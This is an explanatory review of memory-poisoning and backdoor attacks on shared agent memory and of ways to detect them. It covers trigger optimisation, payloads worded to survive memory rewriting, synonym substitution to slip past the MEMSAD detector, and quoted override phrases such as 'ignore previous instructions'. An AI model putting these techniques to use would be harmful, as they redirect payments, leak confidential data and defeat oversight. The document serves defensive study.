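# Detecting poisoned and backdoored memory entries in multi-agent LLM systems

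## How agents share memory and how it is poisoned

Memory poisoning is an attack on software agents built on large language models (LLMs). In such an agent, the model reads a task, then repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or an email client, and reads the results until it has an answer. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give the agent a long-term memory, which is a database of notes. In many systems, several agents, or many users of one agent, share this database. An attacker who gets one false or backdoored note into it can change what agents do weeks later, in conversations the attacker never sees.

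A memory entry is a single stored item, such as a fact, an instruction or a record of a past task. A poisoned entry is one that an attacker planted to make agents believe or do something the attacker wants. Detection means finding these entries among thousands of legitimate ones, if possible before any agent acts on them.

### From writing to use

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as having three parts: a store, a write function that updates the store based on whatever the agent is currently reading, and a retrieval function that returns some of the stored entries in response to a query. The store can hold facts (a user's preferences, a company policy), records of past tasks and their outcomes, and step-by-step procedures that the agent loads for matching tasks. Procedures are the most dangerous to poison because the agent carries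 them out directly.

Few current systems save a conversation word for word. Memory packages such as Mem0 and LangMem use an LLM to pick out the facts worth keeping and rewrite them as short notes. An attack payload that depends on exact wording may not survive this step.

Retrieval usually works by embedding similarity. An embedding model E converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes a vector for each entry and another for each new query, and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between them:

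sim(q, k) = E(q) · E(k) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(k)‖)

Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If a query about a supplier has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a note about the same supplier has (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A note about the office party at (0.6, −0.8) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The system returns the few entries with the highest scores. The score doesn't depend on whether an entry is true, who wrote it or when, so an attacker only needs a note whose vector is close to that of the targeted query.

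The software then places the retrieved entries in the prompt next to the user's request, and the model receives all of this as one run of text. According to Dash and colleagues, the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data or tell which source a passage came from.

### One store, several readers

Sharing a memory saves agents from repeating work. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions from hospital records. Doctors and nurses all use one memory, because a query the agent has solved for one of them is a worked example for the next. Teams of specialised agents also share memory so that once one agent has looked something up, the others can skip the search. In a Slack channel, a single assistant can serve every member and take notes on the whole conversation. *MemPoison*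 (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a message from any member, or from a hijacked account, can then shape the assistant's answers to everyone else.

In a hypothetical company, a research agent looks up suppliers on the web and a payments agent pays invoices. Both use the same memory store. An attacker changes the bank account number on a supplier's web page to their own. The research agent visits the page while comparing prices, and when the session ends, its memory software condenses the session into a few notes, one of which records the account number. Two weeks later, an employee asks the payments agent to pay that supplier's invoice. The request and the note concern the same supplier, so their vectors are close together. The memory search therefore returns the note, and the payments agent sends the money to the attacker.

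The payments agent never opened the web page, so a filter on its incoming web content would have had nothing to examine. The research agent did nothing unusual. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a check confined to a single session cannot cover both the start and the end of such an attack. Memory can also increase the damage. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates where a user wants outgoing invoices forwarded. An agent without memory that obeys the email leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may record the preference and apply it to every later invoice.

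### The ways in

Poisoning memory is easiest for an attacker who controls an agent with write permission, because that agent can write the entry itself. The agent may first behave well for months to earn a high trust score. A user with no special rights can plant entries by asking questions, if the agent saves its answers for later use. An outsider can plant entries without interacting with the agent directly, by leaving text where the agent will read it.

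Dash and colleagues studied the outsider. Their attacker cannot read or edit the memory, does not know which model the agent runs on, and controls only web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs. They exclude malicious agents with direct write access, and also stores that several users share, so their figures give no measure of insider attacks. They find four channels by which outside text reaches memory:

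- The text contains an order to remember something, and the agent obeys it.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant, and the agent judges that the text qualifies.
- The conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can read at once, or the session ends, and the agent condenses everything into a summary for the store.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps it took as a reusable procedure.

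In the last three, the agent's own judgement or summary determines what the entry contains, so the attacker's claim may be stored in the agent's own words. This is one form of laundering, which turns untrusted content into an entry that appears to come from a trusted source.

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 test cases in six attack classes, and ran it on two open agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. For each class, they report how often the poison got into memory and, when it did, how often it influenced a later session. The second figure in each cell below is the product of these two rates, which is the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

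| Attack class | What the attacker relies on | OpenClaw: stored / stored and later acted on | HERMES: stored / stored and later acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An open order to remember something | 18.3% / 8.1% | 42.7% / 36.8% |
| Conditional command | An order that fires when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% / 9.4% | 76.0% / 70.5% |
| Salience-driven compaction | Repetition, which makes a claim look important to the summariser | 45.1% / 5.1% | 85.2% / 59.5% |
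| Policy-conformant fact | A false statement that looks like useful knowledge | 8.3% / 0.5% | 64.5% / 27.2% |
| False precedent | An invented record of a successful past task | 31.7% / 3.7% | 73.3% / 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | A task whose steps, one of them the attacker's, become a saved procedure | not applicable | 58.3% / 36.0% |

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap between them comes from the design of their memories. HERMES saves more freely, condenses its notes at a low threshold, and loads its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session. OpenClaw looks in memory only when the agent calls a search tool, so although a conditional command got into its store two times in three, it seldom had an effect. The absolute numbers deserve less weight than the comparison because Dash and colleagues tested only one model and, for email, Slack and web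 browsing, gave the agent the payload in a labelled block of text instead of through a real tool call.

### Three kinds of poison

The false account number in the supplier example is a plain false statement, and nothing in its wording shows that it is false. To catch it, a detector needs something outside the entry: a second source, a record of where the entry came from, or the harm it does in use. In tests by Wang and colleagues, untriggered false content got into memory in 87 to 100% of attempts. The test questions never retrieved it as the top result, presumably because they were about other subjects. A false statement affects an agent only once someone raises its subject.

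Suppose instead that the note contains a hidden instruction for any agent that reads it to copy invoices to an outside address. Here the text does carry evidence of poisoning, because notes about suppliers rarely contain orders to the reader, and classifiers can look for such orders. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material a model is given to read. The best detected 84% of payloads with recognisable marks, such as explicit orders or heavy repetition, and 42.5% of those without them.

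A backdoored entry has no effect until a request contains its trigger, such as an invented project name, so someone who tests the memory with ordinary questions will get correct answers. To build such an entry, the attacker uses a program to search for a trigger that shifts any text containing it into a region of the embedding space where there are no honest texts. The poisoned entry and the triggered request then land close together, far from everything else. A detector that measures distances between entries may find this tight, isolated cluster, which a detector that checks only the wording might miss.

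The kinds of poisoned entry can overlap. A backdoored entry may contain an instruction or a false statement, and an entry of any kind may be dormant, meaning it has no visible effect until a later session.

### AgentPoison, MINJA and the tests that followed

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) presented the first backdoor of this sort against LLM agents. They assumed an attacker who can insert entries directly and knows the embedding model. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a hospital records agent, using 2 to 20 poisoned entries in memories of 700 to 23,000 items. The abstract claims an average attack success rate above 80%, but this is a retrieval rate. In 81.2% of triggered tests, the search returned only poisoned entries. The agent produced the attacker's chosen action in 59.4% of the tests where retrieval had worked, and the intended effect,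 such as a collision, followed in 62.6%. Lin and colleagues nevertheless repeat the 80% figure in their survey as attack success. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by only 0.74 points on average.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that doesn't need write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is a regular user of an agent whose memory all users share. Through a series of queries, the attacker leads the agent to include a false link in its reasoning, such as that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number, and the agent saves that reasoning as a worked example. The attacker repeats this with less and less prompting, until the saved query looks like an ordinary one. When another user later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, imitates it and returns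 the second patient's data. Across agents for hospital records, web shopping and general questions, 98.2% of injections and 76.8% of attacks succeeded. The poisoned entries are hard to detect because the agent itself wrote the malicious steps.

Both attacks succeed much less often when the memory resembles one in use. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues reran MINJA against a hospital records agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates dropped to 6.67% and zero. The test used only one pair of patients and retrieved entries by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved ten entries per query instead of three, and the rates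 rose to 38% and 27%.

Wang and colleagues tested attacks on three memory packages that rewrite what they store, with 2,000 honest entries in memory and an attacker who could only converse with the agent. AgentPoison, adapted to these conditions, never succeeded in more than 31% of attempts, and MINJA never exceeded 26%. The rewriting step dropped the trigger as noise, stored the trigger and payload as separate notes, or rephrased the trigger so that later requests no longer matched it. The researchers then designed an attack to avoid these failures. Its trigger resembles a proper name, which rewriting models tend to copy exactly, and its wording ties the trigger to the payload so that both end up in one note. With a single poisoned entry, it succeeded in 77 to 95% of attempts. It still succeeded in 82 to 89% when they switched one configuration to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude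 Opus 4.6. The older attacks' low success rates are therefore weak evidence that a rewriting memory is safe against an attacker who has studied it.

In the most recent of these tests, which required the least from the attacker, Yang and colleagues appended poison to a single tool result and let an agent on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with its ordinary tasks. They compared five memory systems, each already filled with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The poison achieved its aim in at least one later task in 45% of runs with Memora, 31% with A-MEM, and none with Letta. Measured per later task, the success rate never exceeded 5.3%. That rate can be enough for a patient attacker, because a long-running agent performs many tasks.

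Memory poisoning has also reached shipped products. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes memory and context poisoning as ASI06 in its top ten for agentic applications. In February 2026 Microsoft's Defender security researchers published *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, which describes "AI recommendation poisoning", the planting of entries in assistants' memories to bias their recommendations. The motive is commercial, so likely attackers are no longer limited to thieves and spies. Security researchers had already described memory attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock in 2025. Those attacks were demonstrations, so they are evidence about whether such attacks work, but not about how common they are.

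### How to measure an attack and a detector

Suppose a memory store contains 1,000 entries, 20 of them poisoned. Testers try 100 times to trigger the poison and ask 200 ordinary questions, 180 of which the agent answered correctly when its memory was clean. All counts in this example are invented.

| Measure | What the testers count | Counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no detector | Attempts in which the attacker's intended answer or action occurs | 60 of 100 | 60% |
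| Attack success rate, with detector | The same | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Recall | Poisoned entries that the detector flags | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| False positive rate | Harmless entries that the detector flags | 49 of 980 | 5% |
| Utility retained | Correct ordinary answers while poison is present, against correct answers from clean memory | 171 against 180 | 95% |

Even at a false positive rate of 5%, 49 of this detector's 64 alarms are false, so reviewers will find about three harmless entries for every poisoned one. If the store held 2 poisoned entries instead of 20, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Real stores are presumably closer to the second case, where a detector that deletes whatever it flags will delete many harmless entries, which shows up as lower utility retained.

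Published attack success rates should be compared with care because papers calculate them differently. In MPBench, the rate is the share of attempts in which the poison gets stored, whatever happens afterwards. Yang and colleagues report 45% by run and 5.3% by task for the same experiment. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, InjecMEM, that succeeds 76.6% of the time once the agent has retrieved the poison and 35.6% of the time over all attempts.

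### Where a detector can act

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory entry into six phases: writing, storage, retrieval, execution, sharing, and removal or rollback. A detector can work in most of these phases, using different evidence in each.

When the agent writes an entry, the system still has the original text and can identify the tool, user or agent that supplied it. A detector that blocks a poisoned entry at this point prevents all later harm from it, but has no information about which future requests will retrieve the entry. Once the entry is in the store, a detector can compare it with all the others and look for contradictions or suspicious clusters. Waiting until then is risky because the memory software keeps merging and condensing notes, and Lin and colleagues warn that a poisoned entry that ends up in a general lesson may gain both retrieval priority and apparent authority.

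A detector that runs at retrieval also has the request and the few entries about to enter the prompt, so it has far less to examine and can check each entry against the current task. Scans at storage and at retrieval can produce different results for the same poison. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory system Graphiti had stored the payload word for word, but the facts it returned for the query omitted it. A scan of the store would have flagged an entry that had no effect on that request.

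A check on the agent's actions is the last chance to prevent harm. It can stop plain false statements that have passed every check of the text, because a payment to an unfamiliar account is suspicious however the note behind it is worded. After the action, investigators have to trace the payment back to the entry, and the entry back to the web page. They also have to look for copies. Yang and colleagues found that agents in all five systems wrote poison back into memory during later tasks, and Lin and colleagues note that deleting one visible entry can leave its content in summaries, search indexes and shared stores, where a later query can retrieve it.

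## Screening the text of an entry before it is stored

Blocking a poisoned entry before it is stored avoids having to search for copies of it later. Some memory systems therefore screen each new entry as an agent writes it, using fixed rules, a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection, or an LLM that judges the text.

A rule looks for a pattern of characters. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tests a rule-based screen with eight patterns for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The screen takes almost no compute to run, but an attacker can get round it by rewording. A classifier is a fairly small language model trained on examples of injections and ordinary text, so it can also recognise wordings that nobody listed. A judge is a general-purpose LLM prompted to say whether the entry is suspicious or to give it a score. It can consider what the entry would lead an agent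 to do, but each judgement requires a model call, and the entry may contain text designed to sway the judge.

### A four-stage pipeline

Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents, combines rules with an LLM. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, evaluated it on behalf of Quantify Labs, the company that develops it. Each new entry goes through up to four stages:

1. Input validation checks the entry's length, its encoding and the structure of its metadata.
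2. A secrets detector looks for passwords, access keys, payment-card numbers and personal data, which should not end up in memory.
3. Injection rules look for orders to ignore instructions, attempts to give the model a new role, and commands to send data elsewhere.
4. An LLM classifier runs if the entry comes from an untrusted or unknown source, if it is going into a store that agents share, or if stage 3 flagged it but let it through. The classifier rejects the entry when its confidence is 0.8 or more. At lower confidence it can only attach a flag.

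The first three stages take tens of microseconds, against about 200 milliseconds for a trained classifier, so they can run on every entry.

Karunanidhi compared the pipeline with other detectors on one set of direct injections, which address the model openly, and one set of indirect injections, which are hidden in tool output. To measure false positives, the study used ordinary text from the Dolly collection and a harder set, NotInject, whose harmless sentences contain words that tend to trigger injection detectors.

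| Detector | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | NotInject sentences flagged | Dolly texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
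| Aegis, all stages, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

The pipeline's recall on indirect injections was 83.2%, largely because many of the test attacks happened to contain strings that looked like credentials. The first three stages caught 155 of the 250 attacks, all through the secrets detector, which flagged those strings. The injection rules caught none. The paper's abstract reports the 83.2% alongside a false positive rate of 1.5%, but that rate is for the pipeline without its LLM stage. With the LLM stage, it is 3.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone did slightly better than the full pipeline on direct injections and clearly better on indirect ones, so the reason to include the earlier stages is that they are faster and cheaper.

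### 360 false statements

Karunanidhi then tested the same pipeline on poison that contained no instructions. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is buried in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model received the true answer, made up a plausible false one, and wrote three short exchanges asserting the false answer in the question's wording. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, and the poison gives the number as 15. The resulting 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the corpus and carried an "untrusted" label, which is one of the conditions for running the LLM stage.

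The pipeline refused none of the 360 false entries. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300, so the memory retained 35% of its utility. For every question, a false entry was the top search result. Poison filled 20% of the retrieved context. The search returned 15 entries, so this means it retrieved all three false ones. In a clean run over the benchmark's full 500 questions, the pipeline did refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because they appeared to contain leaked credentials.

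The 1.2% figure understates how concentrated the poison was, because the attacker knew what the agent would be asked and aimed three entries at each question. The same amount of poison on other subjects would have done much less harm to these answers. However, the model wrote the false entries in a single pass, without tuning them against the search or the screen, and an attacker who did tune them would presumably do better.

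### Can a screen tell that a statement is false?

According to Karunanidhi, a better detector of the same kind would not have helped. Nothing in the wording of the playlist entry shows that it should be rejected. The screen would have to know how many playlists the user has, and an agent with access to that number would not need the memory. The experiment covered only one memory system, so the general claim rests more on this argument than on the count of 0 in 360.

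The argument is strongest for private or arbitrary facts. An LLM judge would probably reject an entry that names Paris as the capital of Germany, because the judge learned otherwise in training. But its training wouldn't have covered a user's playlists or a supplier's bank account. The argument also assumes that the screen uses only the new entry, when it could use other information too.

The screening step could check entries against outside facts. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest that when an entry redirects one patient's record to another, the system should check the redirection against a database that agents cannot alter. In the supplier example from the previous section, the system could compare the account number with the company's own register of suppliers before storing the note. This would catch a false number however the note was worded. But the check only works for facts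 that somebody keeps a reliable record of, and the payments agent could take the account number directly from such a record and ignore the memory. The check therefore seems most useful for a small set of high-stakes details, such as account numbers and patient identities.

A screen could also compare the new entry with those already in the store. In the playlist test the true number was already stored, so a comparison could have exposed the conflict. But it could not have shown which number was right, because stored facts can change for legitimate reasons, such as when someone creates a playlist or a supplier changes banks. If the poisoned entry is stored first, the true entry will look like the wrong one.

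*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a comparison helps. (This benchmark is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues.) The researchers ran its 1,227 cases on ten models. In the simplest cases, one entry directly contradicts what the agent knows, for instance by giving a new address for a company's production server. Other cases split the poison over several entries. For example, one message mentions that there are two servers, a second that the new one is faster, and a third gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. The dormant cases include a note that the month-end financial report should be blind-copied to an outside address.

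The middle three columns below show how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted. The last shows its accuracy without poison.

| Screen at write time | Single entry | Split poison | Dormant poison | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Prompt Guard classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| LLM judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Consistency check | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |

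The consistency check nearly eliminated the simplest attacks but let many of the others through. This is expected, since a message that says a new server is faster contradicts nothing, and neither does a rule about a report that no one has mentioned before. Some of the protection against split poison was luck, because in 39% of split cases, averaged over the write-time defences, the screens admitted the poison but the search then failed to return all the pieces. When the search did return them together, the poison took effect 84% of the time.

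The losses in the last column are about one point at most, but the clean runs stored only each case's background facts and no later changes to them. The benchmark therefore does not measure how often a consistency check would reject a real change of address, and such rejections are probably the check's main drawback in practice.

Other systems compare an entry with the text it came from. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) asks an LLM several times whether the source supports the candidate fact, and stores the fact only if the average score is above a threshold. This is a sensible way to catch notes that an agent has garbled or invented, but it gives no protection when the attacker wrote the source. The supplier's altered web page contains the attacker's account number, so the research agent's accurate note about it passes.

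Checks of this kind can be weak even against unintentional errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested verification on 391 naturally occurring memories, 78 of which the conversation history contradicted or failed to support. With a Qwen model as the verifier, the system kept about 90% of the valid memories but also admitted between 77% and 85% of the 78 bad ones. The rate was 77% when the verifier received more of the history and a more structured task, but with so few bad memories in the test, this improvement could be due to chance.

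### Asking a model how far to trust an entry

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score between 0 and 1 before their hospital records agent could store it. The score starts from a guard model's assessment of whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the question, and whether the answer is correct. Further checks adjust the score, including a search for known poisoning phrases such as "Refer X to Y". Entries with high scores go into memory. When the agent searches the memory, a second filter reduces each entry's score according to its age and drops entries whose scores fall below a threshold.

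The researchers attacked this system with 101 poisoned queries. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as both agent and guard, 151 candidate entries reached the scorer. It accepted 82 of them, each with a score of exactly 1.0, and rejected 69, with a mean score of 0.35. No entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so the scores appeared to indicate high confidence. However, the researchers read the accepted entries and found that 54 of them, about two-thirds, were poisoned and 28 were harmless.

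The second filter could not correct this. Its standard threshold of 0.5 would have removed nothing. The poisoned and harmless entries had the same score, so any threshold that kept the 28 would also have kept the 54. Reducing scores with age would not separate them either, because it lowers the scores of all old entries, poisoned or not.

The paper gives no breakdown of the 69 rejected entries, so the scorer's recall is unknown. Even if all 69 were poisoned, the scorer caught only 56% of the poisoned entries (69 of 123). The 54 poisoned entries that got through all contained the marker "Knowledge:", which is on the keyword list of the moderation layer in front of the scorer. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attribute the failure to overconfidence in the model and do not explain why the keyword check missed these entries.

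With GPT-4o-mini, the same system scored all 23 candidates at 0.4 or lower and rejected them, including the harmless ones. This kept the poison out but left the agent with no memory. The defence did better in the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, where it reduced the overall share of poisoned responses from 62.6% to 27.3%. Its performance evidently depends on the model and on the poison.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, had more success by asking the judge narrower questions. They attacked an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios, each with a blunt and a polite version. One blunt email orders the assistant to copy an outside address on all correspondence about a client. The polite version introduces the owner of that address as a new colleague who handles records, and asks the reader to keep her in the loop. DataFilter,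 a model trained to detect prompt injection, caught neither version in any scenario. PromptArmor, a prompt to a general-purpose model, caught 85% of the blunt emails and 6% of the polite ones. Dash and colleagues found a similar, if smaller, gap between payloads with and without recognisable marks.

The defence that Torres and colleagues propose has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, an LLM decides whether the entry is likely to be useful. At the middle level it assigns four numbers between 0 and 1: how useful the entry is (u), how reliable (r), how well identified and trusted its origin is (o), and how close it comes to being an instruction (t). Two formulas combine them:

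U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The system stores an entry if its usefulness U is above 0.4 and its vulnerability V is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) from an untrusted email (o = 0.2) has V = 0.8, so the system rejects it. A false account number from the same email counts as a fact (t = 0), and V is 0 for any fact, whatever its source. The system therefore stores the number if the judge considers it essential for future work (u = 1), even if the judge also considers it thoroughly unreliable (r = 0), because U is still 0.6.

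At the strictest level, the judge scores the entry on seven criteria, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A bad score on the first of these leads to immediate rejection. A second LLM then checks for signs that the entry has manipulated the judge.

The researchers found that the polite emails were the hardest to detect. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98% of them. The usefulness check alone still admitted between 80% and nearly all of them on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The strictest level reduced this to 15% on average for those three models, but still admitted 77% on Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Adding an LLM check at retrieval reduced the share of attacks that ultimately succeeded to below 12% on the three larger models and to 20% on Llama.

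This protection reduced utility only slightly in the researchers' test. In the memory system they examined in most detail, a score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by at most 0.04 on the larger models. The score fell more with Llama because that model blocked harmless and malicious entries alike. The evidence is still weak in some respects, because the test covered one invented working week with 32 events, the designers chose the formula weights by intuition, and the attacker didn't know about the defence.

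These results are consistent with the 0 in 360. The polite emails still contain a request to include an outsider in confidential correspondence, which a judge can recognise as risky without knowing whether the new colleague exists. A false number of playlists contains no request for a judge to assess.

### False alarms

With published rates in place of the previous section's invented counts, most alarms can still be false. Take a store that receives 10,000 entries, 1.2% of them poisoned, and a screen with a recall of 0.832 and a false positive rate of 1.5%:

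- The screen flags 120 × 0.832 ≈ 100 poisoned entries.
- It also flags 9,880 × 0.015 ≈ 148 harmless ones.
- The share of flagged entries that are poisoned is 100 / 248, or about 40%.

Nobody has measured this figure; it is calculated from rates that Karunanidhi obtained on different corpora. The share of poison comes from the LongMemEval test, the recall from indirect injections, and the false positive rate from NotInject, with the LLM stage switched off. With the full pipeline's false positive rate of 3.5% on NotInject, the share of alarms that are correct drops to about 22%. With its rate of 0.1% on Dolly, the share rises to about 91%. A store full of notes about computer security, where words like "override" and "prompt" are common, is likely to be closer to the 22% case, and a store full of everyday conversation is likely to be closer to the 91% case. The measured recall for plain false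 statements was zero, so if all the poison were of that kind, every alarm would be false.

Bhowmik tested how the defences affected everyday conversation with no attack present, feeding an agent 750 turns from five long conversations three times for each defence. The eight patterns blocked nothing. An LLM judge running on the agent's own model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three in each repetition, and used 1.5% more tokens. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in the answers, but the test was too small to reveal a loss of one or two points.

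False alarms were more common when the same model judged entries at retrieval, where it saw only the short stored note, without the question or the original turn. It dropped 2.2% of the notes it judged and withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions. In a blind audit of 50 dropped notes, only 2 contained anything that justified dropping them. The missing context may not fully explain the difference, because the two judges also had different prompts. Bhowmik suggests also giving the retrieval judge the question and the original turn, but nobody has yet tested whether that helps.

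## Finding poisoned entries by statistics and by comparison

The 360 false statements in the previous section passed the screen because nothing in their wording showed that they were false. A detector has more evidence if it compares an entry with other data. It can measure how close the entry is to users' questions, check who wrote it and when, or test whether it leads the agent to a different conclusion than the agent's other memories do. If the detector has access to the model's internals, it can also look for the traces that malicious text leaves there while the model reads it.

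### Entries that match queries too well

Attackers word their entries to resemble the queries they expect, whereas an honest note matches a later query only because the subject is the same. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose rewordings of a false memory. They kept the version with the highest average cosine similarity to a set of likely queries, provided that a second model judged the meaning unchanged. The resulting entry may be closer to the queries than honest notes are.

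Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses this closeness to detect poison at write time. The detector keeps a rolling list H of recent queries. For each new entry c, it computes the cosine similarity to every query q in the list, then averages the highest value with the mean:

s(c) = ½ · max sim(c, q) + ½ · mean sim(c, q)

The maximum responds to an entry aimed at one query, and the mean to an entry aimed at many. To decide how close is too close, the detector computes the same score for a set of harmless entries and takes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It rejects the new entry if

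s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ is 2 in the main tests. Suppose the harmless entries have a mean score of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the threshold is 0.40. A note with a maximum similarity of 0.50 and a mean of 0.14 scores 0.32, and the system stores it. A poisoned entry with a maximum of 0.78 and a mean of 0.20 scores 0.49, and the system rejects it. (These figures are invented.) The check takes about 2 milliseconds.

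Gowda calibrated the detector on 50 harmless entries, which is few. The paper derives a bound on how far a threshold estimated from N entries can lie from the one that unlimited data would give. With 95% probability, the error is at most

σ · (1/√N + κ/√(2(N − 1))) · √(2 ln 80)

For N = 50 and κ = 2, the bound is about one standard deviation. A threshold meant to be two standard deviations above the mean could therefore be anywhere from one to three above it. With 200 entries the bound is half as large, and the error Gowda observed was even smaller.

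The paper's main theorem covers an attacker who shifts the entry's vector in small steps to get under the threshold. Any small shift that reduces the entry's highest similarity to a past query also makes a search for that query less likely to return the entry. This is almost true by definition, since the detector and the search compute the same quantity. Gowda also proves a converse, that if a detector's score does not always rise with retrieval similarity, some continuous path leads to an entry that ranks high in the search and still passes the detector.

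The theorem requires an embedding model that is differentiable and gives vectors of length 1. It holds exactly when the score is the maximum alone, and needs a further assumption when the score averages in the mean. A separate guarantee, that the detector will catch a given entry, has stricter conditions. The victim's query must already be in the list, and the poisoned entry must be closer to that query, by a set margin, than any harmless reference entry is. Karunanidhi's false playlist entries, which copied the wording of the questions, might meet the second condition, but a false account number in a note worded like any other supplier note would not. A colluding user can also remove the guarantee by sending queries that distort the list.

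Gowda tested the detector on a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, adding 5 to 15 poisoned ones for each attack.

| Attack | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, calibrated on ordinary queries | 0% | 0.870 |
| AgentPoison, calibrated on queries with the trigger | 100% | 1.000 |
| MINJA | 40% | 0.914 |
| InjecMEM | 20% | 0.816 |

The detector flagged no harmless entries in these tests. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned entry scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the detector can have an AUROC of 0.914 on MINJA but a recall of only 40%. Most MINJA entries score higher than most harmless ones, but fewer than half exceed the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them and raise more false alarms.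 Recall on MINJA ranged from 40% to 100% across the paper's tests, depending on the number of poisoned entries and the calibration.

The two AgentPoison rows differ because the attack's entries are close only to queries that contain the trigger. Their similarity to a query is about 0.78 with the trigger and 0.45 without it, so a detector that has processed only ordinary queries finds nothing unusual. The first row is probably more realistic, because the detector examines an entry when an agent writes it, and the attacker has no reason to send the trigger before then.

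The paper's abstract reports a recall of 100% with no false positives, but these figures are for a combination of three other detectors. The most heavily weighted of the three is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system adds to the wording of every legitimate entry so that it can reject entries that lack the pattern. Gowda notes that the watermark fails when agents save content automatically, outside the step the defender controls.

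An attacker who knows the threshold can also replace words with synonyms. With four or five substitutions per entry, 80% of MINJA's entries and all of the other attacks' entries evaded the detector, and searches returned them as often as before. The theorem doesn't cover these substitutions because words change in discrete steps, and embedding models are designed to give synonyms nearly the same vector. The substitutions lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the detector had missed 80% of InjecMEM's entries even before the rewording, so the evasion rates probably overstate the effect of the substitutions. Gowda then added a comparison of letter sequences, which synonyms change, and the detector's recall on the reworded InjecMEM entries rose from zero to 40%.

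### Writers, timing and context

An attacker who plants ten notes from two accounts in one afternoon leaves signs that don't depend on the wording at all. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, built a detector for such coordinated attacks. It runs at retrieval and examines a batch of entries together, in three tiers:

1. A structural detector compares the metadata of the entries. It checks whether they share writers, whether they arrived in a burst, and whether they come from the same context. If the overlap is strong, it flags the batch without calling an LLM.
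2. An LLM judge examines the borderline batches.
3. Batches with no suspicious overlap go through to the agent.

Deshmukh and Das tested this on 12 attacks, in 48 combinations of language model, retrieval method and dataset. Median recall rose from 0.30 to 1.00, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge. A judge that examined entries one at a time caught nothing on Mistral-7B because its scores saturated. On Llama-3.1-70B its scores remained informative, but it caught only 31% of the poison. The structural tier had a recall of at least 0.93 with either model.

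The judge also comes with a bound on its false positive rate:

α + 1/(N + 1) ≈ 0.082

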